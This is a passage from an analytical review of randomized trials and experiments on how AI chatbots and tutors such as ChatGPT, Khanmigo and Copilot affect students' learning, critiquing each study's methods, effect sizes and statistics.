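A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by what they had asked for. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61 percent had it explain things or comment on their own work, 9 percent had it write for them, and 27 percent did both. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

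| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay | First test | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining only | 46 | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Writing only | 7 | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but on a test a week later they scored slightly lower than students who had never had AI. There were only seven of them, and the interval for their test score runs from about one standard deviation below the control group to half a standard deviation above it. When a language model sorted the same conversations as a check, it put 18 students in this group instead of seven.

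The students also chose how to use the tool. Before the assignment, the seven had got 43 percent of the questions right on a test, compared with 27 percent for those who only asked for explanations. Students who hand an essay over to AI may also care less about the topic, in which case they would remember less of it with or without AI. The detector flagged more than half of the middle group's first essays as AI-written, yet that group remembered at least as much as the students who only asked for explanations.

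Experiments that assign people to one way of using AI are better evidence than comparisons of people who chose their own. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards asking for help instead of answers. Steering raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them, including the Turkish comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base, and made no difference in the other two. In one of those two, a British experiment by Franco and colleagues, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. In most comparisons of people who chose how to use AI, including some programmers, those who asked for explanations did better.

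### Why a student would stop learning

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both add to what she knows. Writing also produces the essay, which is better if she knows more. She cares about her knowledge and the essay's quality, and each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the last.

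Without AI, a student who wants a good essay reads and writes more than she would out of interest alone, and she learns as a side effect. An AI tutor can help her learn more from the same reading, which also gives her a reason to read more. If AI writes the essay for her, her own work no longer improves what she hands in, so she works only as hard as her interest in the topic justifies.

The researchers work through an example in which all the model's basic quantities equal 1. Without AI, the student puts 2 units of effort into research and 3 into writing, and gains 5 units of knowledge. If AI writes her essay and doesn't help her understand anything, she puts 1 unit of effort into each and gains 2 units of knowledge. If AI also doubles what each unit of reading teaches her, she gains 5, the same as without AI. If she has the same tutoring but writes the essay herself, she gains 11. The numbers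 are only illustrative, but they show how the same chatbot could more than double one student's learning and more than halve another's.

In the model, a student lets the AI write her essay when its version is good enough and she values the time and effort she saves more than the knowledge she gives up. She may do this even if the AI's essay is worse than her own. Students who value the knowledge less are more likely to do it, which is another reason not to read the table above as showing the effects of each kind of use.

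The model doesn't account for forgetting, and it assumes that an hour of easy reading with a tutor builds knowledge as lasting as an hour of hard reading. Bjork and Bjork's work on desirable difficulties gives reason to doubt that assumption, so the model can't show whether the gain from tutoring lasts.

### A surprise test after 45 days

The longest delay between studying and testing was in a Brazilian trial, which Barcaui describes in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*. In late 2024, 120 business undergraduates each had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT however they liked. The others could use notes, textbooks, libraries and web searches, but no AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the students came to a session without knowing its purpose and took a supervised 20-question multiple-choice test.

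The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right, compared with 68.5 percent for the other group. The difference is 0.68 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 25th, though its interval runs from 0.24 to 1.12 SD.

The ChatGPT group also reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time reduces the score gap from 11 points to 6.5, which suggests that ChatGPT did harm beyond shortening study time. That conclusion is shaky because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The reported averages and SDs for study time imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper gives 4.92. The adjusted scores also imply that an extra hour of study raised scores over three times as much in one group as in the other, although the method assumes the same effect in both.

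Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. But nobody tested the students when they finished studying, and the graph of forgetting curves starts both groups at 100 percent. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them. Students had probably seen most of the material only in classmates' presentations, if at all. If a quarter of the questions were on a student's own topic, and ChatGPT affected only what she learned about that topic, the groups would have to differ by 44 points on those questions to produce an 11-point gap overall. A difference that large is hard to believe, so either ChatGPT also affected what students learned from each other or chance enlarged the gap.

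Nearly 30 percent of the students missed the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the dropouts may have been different kinds of student in each. Barcaui did not check whether the other group avoided AI, and any secret use would probably have made the gap look smaller. The trial is reasonable evidence that students who can stop whenever they like learn less with ChatGPT, but its estimate of how much less is unreliable.

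### People who stopped trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants solved increasingly hard fraction problems, up to ones such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After roughly ten minutes the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone. The third experiment did the same with reading-comprehension questions.

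Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed, and the researchers told them it did not depend on right answers. The table gives results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
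| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment almost certainly overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but GPT-5 could solve those problems for people who couldn't. This rule excluded a quarter of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used easy problems to screen people before any help was available, and excluded about 12 percent of each group. The gap in problems solved fell to 6 points, or 0.19 SD, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

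In all three experiments, the difference between the groups in problems skipped is about half the difference in problems solved. Giving up therefore explains at most about half of the harm, since some of the people who gave up would have got the answer wrong anyway. The rest must come from people who tried and failed. One of the three fraction problems had also appeared during practice, when people without AI worked through it themselves and many in the AI group probably only copied the answer.

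At the end of the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people without AI. These groups had scored similarly on the easy problems at the start, so the comparison is fairer than the one at Middlebury, but people still chose how to use the tool. The 12 percent who said they had not used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people without AI. Having a chatbot but not using it is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

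Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They warn that the effect could build up over months of daily use. But they tested people only in the first minutes after the help disappeared, so the effect may have been brief annoyance at losing it. In the chess trial, the players with the help button trained less, which is some evidence of a longer effect on motivation.

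### Learning from one good example

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found the opposite in a writing task. In their main experiment, 2,238 adults recruited online rewrote a bad cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key points easy to find. Some then practised on a new letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, while others practised without the tool or skipped practice. All of them then rewrote another letter without AI, with money at stake, and did so again a day later.

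During practice, the people who used AI wrote much better letters (by 1.01 SD) while typing about a quarter as much. Unlike the students in the Turkish trial, they kept part of that advantage. Their unaided letters were 0.38 SD better than those of people who had practised alone, and 0.41 SD better the next day. They did not think they had learned more than the others, so if anything they underestimated their progress.

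GPT-4o graded the letters by how well they followed the five principles, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The advantage of practising with AI was smaller when people saw pairs of letters and chose which writer to interview. Writers who had practised with AI were chosen in 54 percent of their comparisons, against 50 percent for those who had practised alone. Much of the gain therefore seems to be in following the lesson's particular style.

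A later experiment with 2,003 people suggests that the gain came from seeing a well-written letter. Some participants only looked at an AI-rewritten letter, which they could not edit, and did no practice. They improved as much as those who had practised with the tool, and the benefit was still there a day later. In another experiment, 49 professional editors rewrote participants' letters and commented on them. Participants who practised with AI instead scored 0.20 SD higher when GPT-4o graded them, but the interview judges rated the two groups equally. Seeing a good version of one's own letter seems to teach a good deal, whether a person or a program writes it.

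This fits badly with the idea that learning depends on effort, but practising alone was an easy comparison to beat. A day later, people who had done so performed no better than people who had skipped practice, so a few minutes of rewriting without an example to copy taught them almost nothing. People can also see what makes a cover letter good, such as short sentences and bold type, and use it in their next letter, whereas a student who reads that (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 is 11/20 learns nothing about how to get there. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and programming.

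### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in several ways, so no single comparison can show why their results differ. Another laboratory experiment helps a little. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin exactly 25 minutes to study an economics text, with or without an AI tutor based on GPT-4, and then tested them. The table compares this experiment with the others, using the second fractions experiment from Liu and colleagues because it is the more reliable of their two.

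| Experiment | Study time | Did people know that right answers or good work on the unaided test would earn a reward? | Delay before the test | Effect of AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes, same in both groups | Yes, lottery tickets | None; 1 week | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 25 minutes for everyone | Yes, cash | None | +0.23 |
| Lira and colleagues | Free, about 4 minutes | Yes, cash | None; 1 day | +0.38; +0.41 |
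| Barcaui | Free, over two weeks | No, the test was a surprise | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues | Free, about 10 minutes | No, pay was fixed | None | −0.19 |

The delay before testing can't explain the pattern. Liu's participants did worse when tested moments later, while the Middlebury students were still ahead after a week. Forgetting could erase a gain like the Middlebury students' by day 45, but it would not turn that gain into a large loss.

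Study time probably explains part of the difference in results. In both experiments with equal time, students learned more with AI, while Barcaui's students used ChatGPT to spend less time studying. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues in which the students who finished their homework fastest lost the most from AI. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as other students scored the same as those students. But Lira's participants learned more with AI even though they practised for slightly less time.

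Motivation fits the results best. People gained from AI in every experiment where they knew that unaided work would earn a reward, and lost in both experiments where they did not. The model of effort offers an explanation, because people with more to gain from knowing the material have less reason to let AI do the work. At Middlebury, 61 percent of users asked only for explanations or comments, while in the second fractions experiment 61 percent mainly asked for answers.

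The pattern across these five experiments could be due to chance, though, and none of the researchers varied the reward. Liu and colleagues also told participants to feel free to ask for answers, which would have encouraged them to do so whatever they were paid. Other experiments don't fit the pattern. The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, as their practice did, and they still did worse on it after practising with GPT Base. In the British experiment by Franco and colleagues, students who practised Esperanto with ChatGPT in a supervised session did no better on a paid test than students without it. The ChatGPT group had also attempted fewer practice questions.

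The kind of task also matters. In Berlin and at Middlebury, the tests covered facts and concepts that a chatbot could explain directly, so it could supply knowledge that participants lacked. Liu's participants had already shown that they could do simple fractions, so AI mainly took away practice, which an explanation can't replace.

These experiments give mixed support to the common advice that students should try the work first and turn to AI afterwards. Fischer and colleagues expected this to help, and had some students read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students without one, but those who had to wait did not score significantly higher. The difference between early and late access was only marginally significant. Students who had waited sent the tutor a burst of long messages once it became available,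 whereas the others asked questions gradually as they read. The tutor mainly benefited students who started with weaker scores and said they were not prone to procrastinate.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took an unaided test. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They did not include Barcaui's trial, which appears to meet their criteria and would have lowered the average a little. Only one of the 14 experiments had a separate retention test, given a week after a programming course for 69 young beginners.

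## Khanmigo in Tennessee and a course chatbot in Maryland

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people an AI tool and a task to use it on. A school can put an AI tutor on every laptop, but the students decide whether to use it. In two trials from 2026, one in Tennessee middle schools and one at the University of Maryland, students had this choice for a term or longer, and in both they made little use of the AI.

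### Two years of remedial mathematics

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who score low on the district's mathematics test attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, remedial students practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions but withholds answers. In the other grades, teachers ran the sessions as usual.

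Control classes in 14 of the 18 schools used practice software such as IXL or Waggle at least some of the time. The trial therefore compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with the remedial teaching that schools already had. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

Oreopoulos and Low measured learning with a standardized test that every student in the district takes three times a year. Students leave the remedial programme when their scores improve. If the package works, more of its students will leave, so analysing only those who remain would miss its successes. They therefore kept every student in the analysis, including those who left. By the last term about 40 percent had left, so the averages include many students who no longer used the package.

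The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, on everyone in the chosen grades who had entered the programme. The intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| School year | Hours of practice per student | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.7 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| 2025–26 | 10.8 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Both years together | | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |

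An effect of 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Results were better in the second year, when students practised nearly twice as much, but the difference between the two years is not statistically significant.

Students in the chosen grades spent about 61 percent of their second-year terms in the remedial sessions. If the package helped them only during those terms, its effect on a student who attended all year is 0.084 divided by 0.61, or about 0.14 SD. Scaling the interval the same way gives a range from about zero to 0.28. If students who left kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

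The gains are small compared with those from intensive human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year. But such tutoring costs several thousand dollars per student, while the Khan Academy licence cost about $15 and the schools were already staffing the sessions.

The trial ran far longer than the others, but it can't show whether the gains last. Students who had used the package in the first year started the second with no detectable advantage, though the first-year effect was so small that the researchers could not have detected any part that remained. The district's test may also overstate the package's effect somewhat, because Khan Academy imports each student's scores on that test and uses them to choose practice in the four areas it covers. Tennessee's annual state test has no such link, and Oreopoulos and Low plan to add those results once they are final.

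### How much the AI added to the practice

The researchers compared their results with an earlier study by Eames and colleagues, which estimated how much students gain per hour on Khan Academy without AI. Using differences between classrooms on the same platform and test, that study found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour over a year, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, the 10.8 hours that students practised in the second year of the trial would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The actual gain was 0.08 SD.

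Practice alone can therefore explain the whole result, though Khanmigo may still have contributed. Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gain less from each hour, yet these remedial students gained about as much per hour as students in the most efficient classrooms. Khanmigo could explain some of that, but so could a teacher supervising a small group. The trial's estimate of the gain per hour is also very imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to about 0.016 SD.

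Among students who had Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low found that each extra skill mastered per week went with a score 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Chatting more with Khanmigo also went with slightly higher scores, but this link vanished when they compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. They take this as a sign that practice raised the scores. But if Khanmigo helped students by getting them to master more skills, this comparison would hide that help.

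Stronger evidence is that students rarely wrote to Khanmigo. For 563 students in the second year, the researchers matched every message to a log of about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Ninety-six percent of the students messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17 percent of the sessions in which she made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

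When students did write after a mistake, the median conversation contained only three messages from the student. The researchers sorted all the messages into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
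| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the task | 9.3% |

One student worked out that an angle had to be 60 degrees by ruling out the other options, and explained this when Khanmigo asked. Another asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Bare answers were the largest group, and they are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be doing as little as possible, but short replies are also a natural response to a tutor that teaches by asking questions. The answers that the Turkish students proposed to GPT Tutor are ambiguous in the same way.

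### Khan Academy's reply

Sal Khan had already told the news site Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he again concedes that use was low, but argues that the effects of 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the result and that readers should focus on 0.14. He stresses that the control classes used rival products, so the figure measures what Khan Academy added beyond those products.

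He is right about the control classes, and a school choosing between programmes needs that comparison. But he misdescribes the 0.14 SD figure. Oreopoulos and Low got it by dividing the average effect by the share of terms that students spent in the remedial programme, not by isolating the students who stayed for the whole second year, as he writes. When they did limit the analysis to students still in the programme, the effect per term was 0.039 SD, almost the same as the 0.040 SD for everyone. They consider that comparison biased against the package, for the reason already given, but it doesn't support a larger figure.

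Khan also speculates that the effect might have been higher if the students who left had stayed and kept improving at the same pace. The calculation behind 0.14 already assumes that those students gained nothing more from the package after leaving.

Khan blames the low use of Khanmigo partly on students having to open it themselves. Khan Academy has since rebuilt its classroom version so that Khanmigo takes part in the practice, and all its school districts are due to use that version in 2026–27. During the trial, on January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded. The share of exercise sessions in which students wrote to Khanmigo did not detectably change. The redesign changes more than whether the window opens, but this result gives some reason to doubt that inconvenience was the main obstacle.

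### Help that comes after a mistake

A one-lesson experiment in the same district tested a more proactive tutor and included the group that the Khanmigo trial lacked. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 middle-school students used NUMI, a mathematics website with short videos, practice problems, instant feedback and worked solutions. This is the Tennessee experiment in which students with an AI tutor learned slightly more. Alp Sungu, one of the Turkish trial's researchers, also worked on it.

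When a student logged in, the program randomly assigned her to practise with an AI tutor beside the problems or on the same website without AI. It also assigned her to work with or without a mastery rule, which required her to watch at least a minute of the video and get three questions in a row right before moving on. Students without the rule could move on after attempting one question. The program gave each student one of two topics to practise. About a week later, every student took a short test on both topics, so the one she hadn't practised served as a control.

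The researchers expected the mastery rule to give students a reason to use the AI properly. A student who gets an answer from the tutor still has to solve the next question herself, so copying leaves her stuck on the same exercise.

The rule on its own greatly changed how students practised but hardly changed what they learned. In the first exercise, students under the rule completed 4.6 more questions than the others and got 1.2 more right, so they were right on only about a quarter of the extra questions. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to reach three right answers in a row, so a teacher looking at the website's records would have seen many more students who had "mastered" the topic. Yet students under the rule did not clearly do better a week later. As Rohrer and Taylor's experiment on blocked practice would suggest, getting three problems of one kind right in a row is weak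 evidence that a student will recognise that kind a week later.

The AI tutor led students to complete about one question fewer in the first exercise and spend longer on each question, but they were right more often on the questions they attempted. The difference was clearest after mistakes. Students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover, though recovering took more time because the tutor walked them through the problem. These effects were larger under the mastery rule.

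A week later, students who had both the AI tutor and the mastery rule did about three percentage points better than students with the rule alone on the question matching the first exercise. The two groups did equally well on the question about the topic they had not practised, which suggests that the AI group was not simply stronger to begin with. Three points is a small gain, but a single lesson of practice without AI had added only about that much.

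But the gain is only marginally significant, and it comes from one question in one of several comparisons. With that many comparisons, chance will often produce one result of this size. The experiment is better evidence of how a tutor changes practice than of how much it teaches. It also shows why the two Tennessee trials could differ. NUMI's tutor had many built-in nudges, and its students had to keep working until they succeeded, whereas students with Khanmigo had to start using it themselves and could carry on without it.

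### The 5 percent problem

In 2024 Laurence Holt coined the term "5 percent problem" for a pattern in research on educational software, where the largest benefits often come from a small, self-selected group who use a program heavily. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* in The Hechinger Report (Barshay, 2026), only about one student in twenty typically uses such a program as intended, however well it works for those who do.

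If a program raises scores by 0.3 SD for the 5 percent of students who use it as directed and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 SD. That would be hard to distinguish from zero even in a trial with 10,000 students. A school that paid for every student would get almost nothing for 95 percent of its money. The company could still report a large advantage for its heavy users, who are more motivated to begin with, like the MOOC learners who paid for a certificate.

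Setting aside time for the program doesn't always solve this. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with children in grades 1 to 5. The trials had 355 students, each with two 30-minute sessions a week, according to *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*, a summary from NSSA at Stanford. Some children worked alone, and others had a person with them who encouraged them and helped with technical problems but didn't teach. Among the children working alone, nearly half never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week out of the sixty available.

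The helpers were after-school staff in one district and older students who read well in the other, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). They did not make children more likely to log on. Oreopoulos and Low, citing the same trials, say the helpers raised use but not achievement. The helpers therefore seem to have got some children to spend longer on the platform without bringing in those who avoided it.

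In the Khanmigo trial, practice took place in a compulsory session with a teacher, so students averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, roughly what the developer recommends. The median American user logs only a few hours a year. The trial therefore avoided the 5 percent problem for the exercises, but not for the AI tutor, because talking to it was optional.

Another product, a mathematics website called Goblins, seems to have reached more students. Barshay describes a study of about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who used it in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped with each step by text, on a shared whiteboard, or aloud through a cartoon version of the teacher. The tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages. Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science at the University of Maryland and worked on the study, suspects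 that the talking avatar appealed to children who are usually hard to engage, including English learners.

The half of students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. This is only a correlation. Students who do their assigned problems are probably more motivated, and teachers decided who got problems. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to commission a randomized trial.

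The size of the difference is another reason for caution. Students in the second year of the Khanmigo trial gained about 0.008 SD per hour of practice, so a gain of 0.11 SD would take about 14 hours at that rate. The minimum of two problems a week adds up to a little over 50 in a school year, or about four hours at five minutes each. Many students will have done more than that, and an hour with Goblins may teach more than an hour with Khan Academy, but motivation probably explains part of the gap. Whether Goblins escaped the 5 percent problem also depends on the usage threshold, since only 6 percent of the students used it for half an hour a week, a more usual recommendation for such programs.

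### A chatbot in thirty Maryland courses

Jing Liu also ran a randomized trial of a chatbot the University of Maryland had developed for its own courses. The university had tried it in a few dozen classes and then invited instructors to join a study in autumn 2025, according to its *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted to know whether the chatbot worked before giving it to all 40,000 students. She is also a co-author of the paper, which is a possible conflict of interest.

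*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors in each group would get the chatbot. The chatbot was part of the course website, ran on GPT-4o, and drew on readings and other materials the instructor had selected.

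The chatbot, which the paper calls an AI tutor, gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards the answer. Only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Most students therefore had a general chatbot with access to the course materials.

The clearest results come from comparing sections of the same course. Students whose instructor had the chatbot got final grades 0.37 SD lower, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They viewed 0.37 SD fewer course pages and were active on the website on 0.51 SD fewer days. Their recorded participation, which counts discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Homework scores did not improve and may have fallen. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

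In the full sample, which adds pairs of similar but not identical courses, grades fell by 0.27 SD. The later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a drop of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10 percent level. So the evidence of lower grades depends heavily on the courses where the researchers could compare two or more sections.

### A large loss from a tool that few students used

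Bartanen (2026), an education professor, objects in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that few students used the chatbot. According to the study's own figures, only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those users had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science courses, around exam dates. He argues that effects this large are implausible for a tool used so little, and that he would have expected no effect at all.

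A short calculation supports him. Suppose the chatbot harmed only the students who used it. The other 85 percent would then have lost nothing, and the 15 percent who used it would have to account for the whole average loss:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to below the 1st percentile. If a single session did no harm, the 9 percent of students who used the chatbot more than once would each have lost about 4 SD. For participation, the same calculation gives 6 SD per user. The 15 percent figure covers all the courses, and use may have been higher in the sections behind the 0.37 estimate. But the full sample's loss of 0.27 to 0.29 SD still implies about 1.8 to 1.9 SD per user. Practising with GPT Base lowered the Turkish students' exam scores by about 0.19 SD, and nearly all of them presumably used it.

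So either the chatbot affected students who never opened it or something else lowered the grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues argue for the first explanation. According to Bartanen, they write that readers must take "the broader AI environment in the university and society into account". *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a blog post by the pseudonymous L O L G O P (2026), summarizes their argument more fully. By putting an AI assistant on the course page, an instructor may have made AI seem expected or at least allowed. Students could then have relied more on ChatGPT and similar tools, which the researchers' records would not show. The post reports that grades also fell among students who never used the chatbot.

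This explanation is plausible, because an offer alone can evidently change how people approach a course. In the Stanford programming course, offering students GPT-4 lowered the share who took the exam, although only 14 percent of them had used it by then. But that drop was about 4 percentage points, on an optional exam in a free course. In Maryland, the average student, who never used the chatbot, would have had to lose about a third of a standard deviation because of what its presence implied about AI. Students in the other sections also had ChatGPT, and by autumn 2025 most of them had surely formed their own habits with it.

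The homework scores also count against the idea that the course chatbot signaled to students that AI was allowed. When students use a general chatbot to do their work, the work usually gets better, as it did in the Turkish classes and at Middlebury. If the course chatbot's presence had led many students to use AI for their assignments, their homework scores should have risen, but they stayed level or fell. If missing assignments pulled the scores down, then the harm came from students doing less work altogether, which such a signal doesn't easily explain.

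Differences between instructors could produce much of this pattern without any effect of AI. Instructors of the same course may grade differently and assign different numbers of quizzes and discussion posts. If one assigns ten online quizzes and another assigns five, students in the second class will show less participation, however hard they work. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with 15 instructors on each side, sizable differences could remain by chance.

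If instructors' average grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 student SDs for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the difference between two groups of 15 instructors would have a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/15), or about 0.15. A gap of at least 0.29 SD in either direction would then occur by chance about one time in twenty. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare. The 0.4 is a guess, and instructors' records from earlier terms would give a better estimate.

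The chatbot may also have changed what instructors did. An instructor who expects students to use AI might move marks from homework to supervised exams, or drop online discussions that a chatbot could write. Those changes would be an effect of introducing the tool, even on students who never used it. But lower grades on harder assessments would not show that students had learned less. Course grades are a poor measure of learning here because each instructor sets and marks her own assessments.

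The larger losses among first-generation students fit a real effect slightly better than chance differences between instructors, because a strict grader is strict with everyone. But less-prepared students may also do worse under a demanding instructor, and the researchers found little evidence that the effects differed between other groups.

All this makes Bartanen's doubts about the size of the harm persuasive, though it is as hard to establish from this trial that the chatbot had no effect as that it had a large one. The evidence on how students used the chatbot is firmer. About 74 percent of their requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and 11 percent concerned practice or preparing for tests. Only 0.7 percent, about 24 of the term's 3,460 requests, asked for feedback on the student's own work. In surveys, users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say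 that they had asked their instructors fewer questions about the course. Students chose whether to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the responses suggest that some students used it in place of a person who could have looked at their work.

Instructors in Maryland got a finished product, with articles and videos on how to use it and a weekly email about usage. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested the opposite approach. The researchers asked each instructor to design an AI tool for their own class, and gave them technical help and a place to share ideas. The trial covered about 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and found that the tools improved learning. The researchers excluded classes that allowed AI in exams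 from that analysis, so the gain was in what students could do without it. The instructors knew their students and subjects, and someone who has built a tool has more reason to use it in assignments. The improvement may be due as much to the instructors' extra attention as to the AI.

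## Teacher-led AI lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

School teachers ran the AI lessons in two trials in West Africa. The World Bank tested after-school English sessions in Nigeria in 2024, and Google and Fab AI, an education-technology organisation, tested mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone in 2025. Both teams reported gains of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which they described as equivalent to more than a year of schooling.

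### English after school in Benin City

The Nigerian trial took place in nine public schools with computer rooms. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*) invited every first-year senior secondary student, most of them about 15 years old, and just over half signed up. A lottery offered places to 657 of the volunteers and assigned 671 to the control group. In June and July 2024, students offered places could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week, using Microsoft Copilot, a free general chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

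About 30 students came to each session. The teacher began by introducing a topic from the English curriculum that they were also covering in their ordinary lessons. Students sat in pairs, two to a computer, and typed in an opening prompt from the session guide. The researchers had written these prompts to make Copilot explain and ask questions instead of just answering, and to use names and customs from southern Nigeria. Each pair then asked its own questions, did exercises and got feedback while the teacher walked around and kept them on topic. Teachers also helped students spot the chatbot's false statements, according to the World Bank's blog. At the end, the group discussed what they had learned and found hard.

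Copilot therefore acted as a tutor only because of the prompts and the teachers. The prompt for GPT Base in the Turkish trial also instructed the model to tutor, but students mostly used it to get answers. In Benin City, a teacher watched for students using Copilot that way.

After the last session, students took a supervised multiple-choice test on paper, covering English, knowledge of AI and basic digital skills. Those offered the sessions scored 0.31 SD higher overall than the control group, but this overstates the programme's benefit because the control group had received no lessons on AI. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.238 SD (0.23 in the paper's summary), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

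When the researchers left out one school, Idia College, which supplied roughly 30 percent of the students tested, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. They attributed the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not by itself halve it. The figures imply a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 SD at Idia College and about 0.16 SD elsewhere. Students with better earlier results gained more, as did those from better-off homes.

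### The students who missed the test

Sixty-four percent of the students offered a place took the final test, compared with 50 percent of the control group. The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, but the students who took the test may have differed between groups.

De Simone and colleagues tried to bound the bias from uneven test attendance. They removed the surplus of tested students from the programme group, dropping the highest scorers for the worst case and the lowest scorers for the best case. They report a range of 0.20 to 0.24 SD for English, which looks far too narrow. With attendance of 64 percent in the programme group and 50 percent in the control group, the surplus is about 22 percent of the programme students who took the test. Dropping the top 22 percent of a bell curve lowers its average by nearly 0.4 SD, so the worst case should eliminate the English gain.

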